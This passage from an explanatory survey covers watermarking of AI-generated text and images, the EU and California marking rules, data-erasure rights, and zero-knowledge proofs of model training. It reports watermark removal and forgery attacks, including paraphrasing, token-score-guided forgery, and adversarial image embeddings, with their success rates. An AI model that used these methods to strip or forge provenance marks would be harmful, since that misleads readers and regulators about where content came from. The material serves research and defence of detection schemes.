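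The proof also assumes that the signature scheme is secure and that the hash functions are perfectly random. If the encoded signature has n bits, the first block and the signature together take up ℓ + ℓn tokens. Any watermarked text at least that long passes the check, except with negligible probability. Without the public key, no efficient algorithm can tell watermarked text from ordinary output with an advantage of more than about 2^−cα, for some constant c. Fairoze and colleagues call this distortion-freeness, which corresponds to undetectability in the survey.

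The robustness guarantee requires 2(ℓ + ℓn) consecutive tokens to survive unchanged. The factor of two ensures that the surviving passage contains a complete signature wherever it begins. The unforgeability guarantee is that anyone who produces a new text that passes must have copied at least one run of ℓ tokens from the provider's output, which is weak when ℓ is small. The signature covers only the first block, and Fairoze and colleagues acknowledge that a forger could try to attach different text to it. They make this harder by having each later hash depend on the blocks before it, but they still prove only that the forger must have copied one run.

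### The cost in length and time

Suppose a signature has 300 bits and each bit takes 16 tokens. The signature needs 4,800 tokens, or roughly 3,600 words of English. The robustness guarantee would apply only if more than 9,600 consecutive tokens survived unchanged, about the length of a long magazine article. Changing a single word can destroy the signature embedded in that stretch of text, so light copy-editing could remove the watermark from a whole document.

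In their experiments, Fairoze and colleagues measured blocks in characters, because software does not always divide the same text into the same tokens. They embedded 328 bits, or 360 when they allowed for errors. This took about 1,000 tokens with blocks of 16 characters and about 2,000 with blocks of 32. Most emails and social media posts are shorter than even 1,000 tokens.

Putting more bits into each block would shorten the text but take more computing. With β bits per block, the model needs 2^β attempts per block on average to find a match. To embed 328 bits at one bit per 16-character block, the model would have to generate about 10,500 characters, including the ones it discards. At eight bits per block, the finished passage would be only 656 characters long, but the model would have to generate about 168,000 to produce it. Each block would also need well over eight bits of min-entropy,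 which ordinary prose may not have.

Generating text with the watermark was slower than without one, but about twice as fast as with an earlier secret-key scheme by Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir. Detection took about 0.01 seconds, compared with 10 to 10,000 seconds for the earlier scheme, but the detector was given the signature's starting position. To check quality, Fairoze and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to grade 250 texts from each method from 0 to 100. The average grades all fell between 27 and 40, with or without a watermark, and the differences were not statistically significant. The grades varied so widely that this test could have missed a small loss of quality.

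### Can a public watermark survive editing?

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues proved in *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023) that no watermark, public or secret, can withstand every efficient attacker who wants to keep the quality of the text. They assume that the attacker can judge quality and can make random changes that often preserve it, and they expect both to become easier as models improve. Their result is consistent with the proof by Fairoze, Garg and their co-authors, which guarantees only that the watermark survives in long unedited passages.

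A watermark can be designed to survive some edits without surviving all of them. In *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures*, Lin, Shahabi and Song (2026) count a text as forged only if it is far from everything the model wrote. Under this definition, the report with the changed verdict is a close copy rather than a forgery, so one detector can be both robust and unforgeable. The definition also protects a person who reads a model's answers and then writes something substantially different. The usual false positive guarantee does not cover her, because her writing is no longer independent of the key.

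In their construction, each block of text carries a signature of the block before it. The signature includes a hash that lets a checker test whether a block is close to the original without having the original. A stronger version recovers the original wording, so a reader could see, for example, that "acquitted" had been changed to "convicted" and decide whether to blame the provider.

The secret-key version tolerates changes to a constant fraction of each block. The public version can use the scheme by Fairoze, Garg and their co-authors as a component, but it tolerates changes to only a fraction that shrinks as the blocks grow. Both versions cover only substitutions, because inserting a word shifts all the later text out of alignment with the blocks, and the guarantee no longer applies. Lin and colleagues prove that the two properties are compatible, but they offer no implementation, so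 their work doesn't show that a usable system is near.

For images, public detection has run into the problem of adversarial examples. In *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025), which Garg did not co-write, Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues start from an embedding, a list of numbers that should stay nearly the same when someone crops or compresses a picture. The provider signs the embedding and hides the embedding and its signature in the picture with an ordinary robust watermark. The checker extracts them, verifies the signature and compares the signed embedding with the embedding of the picture being checked. Fairoze and colleagues prove that the scheme is robust, unforgeable and publicly detectable if its components are.

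The embedding is the weak component. Since the detector is public, a forger can study the embedding model and look for a different picture that matches a signed embedding. Fairoze and colleagues tested how well current models separate altered copies of a picture from unrelated pictures, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. One of the best models scored 0.986 on ordinary images, but only 0.057 after an attack that changed each colour value by at most 4 steps out of 255. At that score, the model nearly always ranked the unrelated picture as the better match.

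Models that performed better on ordinary images also resisted attack slightly better, so progress in computer vision may help. Limited space is a smaller obstacle. Common signatures take at least 384 to 3,072 bits, and one public image watermark could reliably hold only about 200. The image could carry a reference to a database instead of the signature, but detection would then fail whenever the database was offline.

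### What a public detector costs a provider

Since no cryptographic scheme for text is yet robust, fast and publicly checkable, a provider might consider publishing the detector of an ordinary statistical watermark. Researchers at Meta and the University of Maryland measured the risk. Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026), in *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, used 1,000 questions and human answers from an online forum. They tried to remove the watermark from a model's answers, which averaged 360 tokens, and to forge one onto the human answers. The detector's threshold allowed one false positive in 1,000. For a watermark with two keys, both exposed through the detector, the attacks succeeded at these rates:

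| Attack | No detector access | Yes-or-no answers | Score for every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal by rephrasing | 82.0% | 92.9% | 99.5% |
| Removal by changing 10% of words | 6.7% | 8.4% | 97.8% |
| Forgery by rephrasing | 0.1% | 0.3% | 6.2% |
| Forgery by changing 10% of words | 0.1% | 0.1% | 48.3% |

Keeping the detector secret does little to prevent removal, because plain rephrasing already removes the watermark four times out of five. Forgery, however, almost never works when the detector gives only yes-or-no answers, and it becomes a serious threat when the detector returns detailed scores. On a green-list watermark with one key, such scores raised the success rate of forgery by rephrasing from 0.4% to 78.6%. A detector that reports a single overall probability for the text is about as risky as one that scores every token.

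As a compromise, Milis and colleagues split the watermark between two keys. The provider randomly picks one of them for each token. The public detector checks only the first key, while the provider keeps the second secret and can test for both. In untouched text, the two signals should be about equally strong. An attacker guided by the public detector changes mainly the public signal, and the provider can test whether the imbalance is larger than chance would produce.

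This catches many attacks but not all. When the detector gave detailed scores, a careful attacker who limited the imbalance could forge a watermark that passed the public detector in 99.9% of attempts, and 44.7% of attempts also escaped both of the provider's private tests. When the detector gave only yes-or-no answers, careful attackers removed the watermark about as often as attackers with no access to it. The evidence therefore supports publishing a split-key detector only if it gives no scores.

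The private key also brings back the conflict of interest that public signatures avoid. If a text passes the public detector but the provider says it is a forgery, only the provider can run the test that would show this. Milis and colleagues suggest licensing the full detector to regulators and other trusted partners, who could then check such a claim.

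## What the rules on marking and erasure require, and what can be proved

The European Union and California have both legally required AI output to be marked since 2 August 2026. Rights to erasure are older, but regulators are still working out how these rights apply to trained models. None of these laws uses the cryptographers' definitions.

### Europe's four requirements

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable way and make it detectable as AI-generated. Their methods must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". Systems on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Faegre Drinker (2026).

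Providers can show compliance by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). The code is voluntary, and about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, according to the European Commission. A provider that does not sign has to convince the national authorities that its own methods are adequate. In separate guidelines, the European Commission (2026) explains the four requirements, which correspond only loosely to the properties that cryptographers study:

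| Requirement | Meaning in the guidelines | Closest formal property | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | The detector distinguishes the provider's AI output from other content under normal conditions | Low false positive and false negative rates | Both error rates |
| Robust | It still does so after common alterations and deliberate attacks | Robustness and, in part, unforgeability | How much an attacker may change, and how often he may succeed |
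| Interoperable | Detection works across different providers' systems | None | A common standard for watermarks |
| Effective | People can use the result to recognise AI output | Detection, with a readable result | Any numerical measure |

The European Commission's code includes paraphrasing and repeated translation among the ordinary changes a mark should survive. The Meta study found that current text watermarks often fail this test, and the impossibility result by Zhang and colleagues suggests that no watermark could meet an absolute requirement. The law requires only what is technically feasible and in line with the state of the art, so a provider whose watermark disappears under paraphrasing may still comply if no available method does better. Until there are recognised benchmarks, providers test their systems against their own.

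The code requires a watermark in free-form text longer than 200 tokens, or about 150 English words. The shorter version of the signature-based scheme by Fairoze, Garg and their co-authors needed about 1,000 tokens, so it could not mark many of the texts the code covers. Packing more bits into each block would shorten the passage needed, but it would take a lot of computation.

The duty to mark also depends on how far the system changed the content, whereas a watermark depends on how many free choices the model had. The European Commission exempts source code, grammar correction and translation, but not summaries or substantial rewriting. A translation made by Anthropic's model Claude carries a watermark because Claude picks every word, according to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026). Finding a watermark therefore does not show that the law required it. Conversely, a short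 summary full of names and dates may need a mark but give the model few word choices that could carry one.

### Signed labels and hidden signals

For images, audio, video and text inside files such as PDFs, the European Commission's code generally requires two layers of marking: a watermark and a digitally signed metadata label stored with the file. The usual standard for such labels comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. The software that makes a picture records where it came from and signs the record. If someone later alters the picture or the record, the signature no longer matches. However, anyone can remove the label by taking a screenshot.

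The two layers resemble the separate attribution and detection algorithms that Zhao and colleagues proposed. A signed label supports attribution because it is hard to forge, and a watermark supports detection because it can survive some editing. But text pasted into an email or a web form cannot carry metadata, so the code accepts a watermark alone. This would not protect the provider in the case of the edited court report, because the watermark would probably survive the change of verdict.

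Google uses its SynthID watermark for text, images, audio and video, as the United Nations University notes. OpenAI uses SynthID and C2PA labels on images, SynthID alone on audio, and C2PA labels on PDFs. Anthropic marks text with a version of SynthID that chooses between likely words using a key and the few preceding words instead of a random number. Anthropic also attaches C2PA labels to supported files.

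OpenAI has its own text watermark, textGrain, which ChatGPT uses only in the EU. Suppose "grey" and "overcast" are equally likely to be the next word. The system prepares two adjusted versions of these odds, perhaps 70 to 30 and 30 to 70, which average to the original. The secret key selects one version, and the model draws a word from it at random. Over 200 such choices, the word favoured by the key would appear about 140 times, compared with about 100 by chance. In real text, fewer choices are this evenly balanced.

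OpenAI tested textGrain with 500 prompts in each of the EU's 24 official languages, allowing 1% false positives. At the baseline strength, the detector found the watermark in 69.0% of Spanish texts and 42.2% of Romanian ones. OpenAI then strengthened the signal in languages where the detection rate was below 60%. If a newspaper checked 10,000 Spanish texts, 1,000 of them written by ChatGPT, the detector at baseline strength would find 690 of the 1,000, miss 310, and wrongly flag about 90 of the other 9,000. The code requires "low error rates" but gives no number, so it does not settle whether these rates are low enough.

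According to OpenAI, a positive result shows only that one of its tools probably processed the content, not how much of it the tool wrote. Anthropic likewise says its watermark cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited.

### Who may run the detectors

The European Commission's guidelines describe an ideal detector as one that any third party can build to a public standard and run on their own device. C2PA labels come close to this because checking a signature requires no secret. SynthID-style text watermarks fall short because a detector on a user's device would have to contain the secret key, exposing it to forgers. A text watermark that met the ideal would need to be something like the publicly detectable watermarks that Garg and his co-authors studied, which are not yet practical for short or edited text.

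For now, the European Commission's code lets providers restrict their text detectors to verified experts, including regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and civil society groups. Anthropic offers its text detector to all these groups in a private preview, according to its *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. Anyone can use its free tool for checking signed files. OpenAI's public page checks images, audio and PDFs, but its text detector is open only to approved research, academic and similar institutions. This is narrower than the code's list, which also includes the media.

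The code justifies the restriction, which it treats as temporary, mainly by the low reliability of text detection. But even a perfectly reliable detector would be unsafe to hand out if it contained the key. Running the detector as an online service keeps the key private, and the Meta study found that yes-or-no answers hardly helped forgers. Unreliable results are therefore a better argument than the risk of forgery against opening such a service to everyone.

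The code also lets users download a signed copy of a detection result, including a timestamp and a hash of the content. A newspaper could use it to prove what the provider's detector reported on a given day, but not that the report was correct.

### California's longer label

The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (SB 942, 2024) covers images, video and audio but not text. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) postponed its start from 1 January 2026 to 2 August. The Act applies to publicly accessible systems with more than one million monthly users. Their providers must offer a free detection tool, which only has to recognise content from their own systems, as TechInformed explains. Providers must therefore let people query a detector, but need not let them run one themselves.

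Providers must also put a hidden disclosure in the content. According to Mayer Brown (2025), it must give the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time and date, and a unique identifier, as far as is technically feasible and reasonable. This comes closer to attribution than the EU rule does. From 1 January 2027, platforms that host AI systems must not knowingly offer systems that omit the required disclosures.

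The hidden disclosure must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" where technically feasible. This requires robustness, but it doesn't specify what tools a person trying to remove the disclosure may use or how often they may succeed, and it doesn't address forgery. A signed C2PA label can hold all the required details and is hard to forge, but it is easy to remove. A watermark is harder to remove but holds little data. The public image watermark mentioned earlier could reliably hold about 200 bits. A typical 128-bit identifier and a 32-bit timestamp would use 160 of them, leaving about 40 for a signature that needs at least 384.

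The unique identifier also raises the privacy problem that Zhao and colleagues described. The detection tool must not reveal personal provenance data, but a provider that records which account received each identifier could still trace an anonymous post. Under the stricter EU guidelines, providers should not process information about the content's creator for marking or detection.

### Erasure covers data about a person

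Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have personal data "concerning" them erased without undue delay. Garg's definition of deletion-compliance instead covers the data that a person supplied, which is often but not always the same data. Clearview AI, for example, trained its facial recognition system on billions of photographs from the internet. *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (Sun, Guggenberger and Shastri, 2026) recounts that when people asked Clearview to erase their photographs, it could not find all the pictures of a given person, and that several regulators fined it in 2022. Under Garg's definition, most of those people would not have counted as deletion requesters, because they had sent Clearview nothing.

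California's general deletion right is closer to the formal definition, since it covers personal information that a business collected from the consumer. The state's separate Delete Act covers data brokers, which sell data about people with whom they have no direct relationship. Since August 2026, brokers have had to process deletion requests that residents submit through a single state website.

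Article 17 of the GDPR gives a person a right to erasure only if the request meets one of six conditions and falls under none of five exemptions, which protect freedom of expression and legal claims, among other things. Sun and colleagues report that regulators found 205 violations in the GDPR's first five years. In 41% of cases, the organisation had misjudged whether a request was valid. Deletion-compliance does not address such mistakes. Sun and colleagues criticise technical research on deletion, including Garg's framework, for largely leaving out the law, though Garg and his co-authors deliberately excluded the question of whether a request is valid.

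Timing is another difference. Google's cloud service promises to erase all copies within 180 days of a request. A backup that disappears on day 180 would pass the formal test if someone examined the memory on day 181, but not on day 100. The GDPR prohibits undue delay, but regulators have not made clear how quickly every cache and backup must be cleared. Deleting everything at once slowed two popular databases by up to 20% in earlier experiments that Sun and colleagues cite.

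The laws are also more lenient than the original definition of deletion-compliance about data that a company has already passed on. If the company has made the data public, Article 17 requires it to take reasonable steps to tell other organisations processing the data about the request. California requires businesses to notify their service providers and the companies to which they sold or shared the data, unless this would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. The original definition does not allow such sharing, so the conditional version fits the laws better.

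Sun and colleagues suggest a more practical way to improve compliance. They translate Article 17 into four tasks: communicating with the person, deciding on the request, erasing data from the systems that process it, and erasing it from storage. They rule out design choices that regulators have already penalised. By their count, this would have fully prevented 80% of the violations in the GDPR's sixth year. The method cannot prove that an organisation has erased the data.

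### When a trained model counts as personal data

The legal question for data derived from someone's records is usually whether it still relates to an identifiable person. A shop that deletes a customer's account can normally keep its total sales for the year. Under the strict formal definition, even keeping that total could count as a failure to delete.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, applied this kind of reasoning to AI in its *Opinion 28/2024* and concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it, directly or through queries, is insignificant, given all the means someone is reasonably likely to use. Regulators can order a developer that trained a model on unlawfully processed data to erase the data or even the model. California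 amended its privacy law, effective January 2025, to make clear that personal information can exist inside an AI system capable of outputting it.

"Insignificant" is similar in role to "negligible" in cryptography, but the Board set no numerical limit. The Board also considers the means people are likely to use, whereas the strict formal definition allows a distinguisher with unlimited computing power. A model could therefore be legally anonymous and still fail the formal test.

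These rules do not specify how a developer should remove one person's data from a model that is not anonymous. Sun and colleagues describe unlearning as a young field with no solution that is both general and efficient. In March 2025, 32 European data protection authorities began a coordinated investigation of how organisations handle erasure requests. But asking an organisation about its procedures does not reveal what remains in a model's weights.

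### Proving how a model came about

An authorised outsider can test marking by generating a thousand texts and running the detector on them. Erasure is harder to test, because a model that no longer outputs a record may still retain information from it. In *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, presented at the ACM CCS conference in 2023, Garg and six co-authors proposed checking the training process instead. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. They used one to show that a particular training procedure, applied to a particular dataset, produced a particular model.

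The owner first publishes commitments to the dataset and the model, so that neither can change later. The owner then proves that every step of the training was correct. For logistic regression, a simple model that predicts a yes-or-no outcome, each step adjusts the weights w using a batch of B examples:

w ← w − (η/B) Σ (σ(w·x) − y) x.

In this formula, x is an example's list of features, y is its correct label (0 or 1), σ turns the score w·x into a probability, and η sets the size of the step. If the model gives a probability of 0.9 to an example whose label is 0, the error is 0.9 and the step moves the weights to lower that probability. An owner who skipped a batch or changed a weight by hand would have only a negligible chance of producing a convincing proof.

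Generic proof systems would be far too slow, so Garg and his co-authors combined two techniques. In the first, called "MPC in the head", the owner splits the secret data into shares and simulates several parties computing on them. The owner commits to a record of what each party would see, and the checker asks to see some of these records. The opened records reveal nothing about the data, but cheating makes some records inconsistent. In a typical version with 16 parties, the checker opens all but one record, so a cheat escapes detection with probability 1/16. After 32 independent rounds, the probability is 16^−32, or 2^−128. The second technique, succinct proofs known as zkSNARKs, helps keep the proof short.

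They tested the method on a 4-gigabyte dataset of 262,144 records with 1,024 features each. The proof was less than 350 megabytes. Some preparation could be done before the data was available. The work that depended on the data but not on the model then took the owner about an hour and the checker a few seconds. The final phase took the owner less than ten minutes and the checker less than half a minute.

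A logistic regression on 1,024 features has about a thousand weights. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Abbaszadeh and colleagues proved the training of an image classifier with 10 million weights. The proof was 1.63 megabytes and took 0.13 seconds to check, however many training steps it covered. Generating it took about 15 minutes per step, so 10,000 steps would take more than three months. In *zkLoRA* (2025), Liao and colleagues reported proofs for language models with up to 13 billion parameters, but only for a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. Such a proof does not cover the personal data used in the original training.

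### What such a proof could add to an unlearning claim

With proofs of this kind, a developer could support a claim to have forgotten someone's record:

1. Before training, publish a commitment to the dataset and give each person a receipt for her record.
2. After a deletion request, commit to a new dataset and prove that it is the old one without that record.
3. Retrain the model and prove that it came from the new dataset.
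4. Prove that the model now answering users is the retrained one.

The fourth step needs a separate kind of proof, because otherwise the developer could retrain one model to show the regulator and keep running the old one. If all four steps succeed, the user no longer has to trust the developer's claim that the deployed model came from the reduced dataset. Deletion-compliance, by contrast, assumes that the collector is honest throughout.

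The proof covers one record, not everything the dataset contains about a person. If a second record quotes her post, or repeats it with one letter changed, the model can still learn from it. The proof also guarantees only that the stated procedure was carried out. If a developer uses a fast approximate method instead of retraining, a proof can show that the method ran correctly, but not that it removed the information. The proof also doesn't prevent the attacks by Gao and colleagues, which succeeded against models that had actually been retrained.

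No proof about a computation can show that other copies of the data or model do not exist. The developer may have the original dataset on another server, or may have given the old model to a partner before the deletion request arrived. Regulators would still need inspections, whistleblowers and penalties to deal with those copies.
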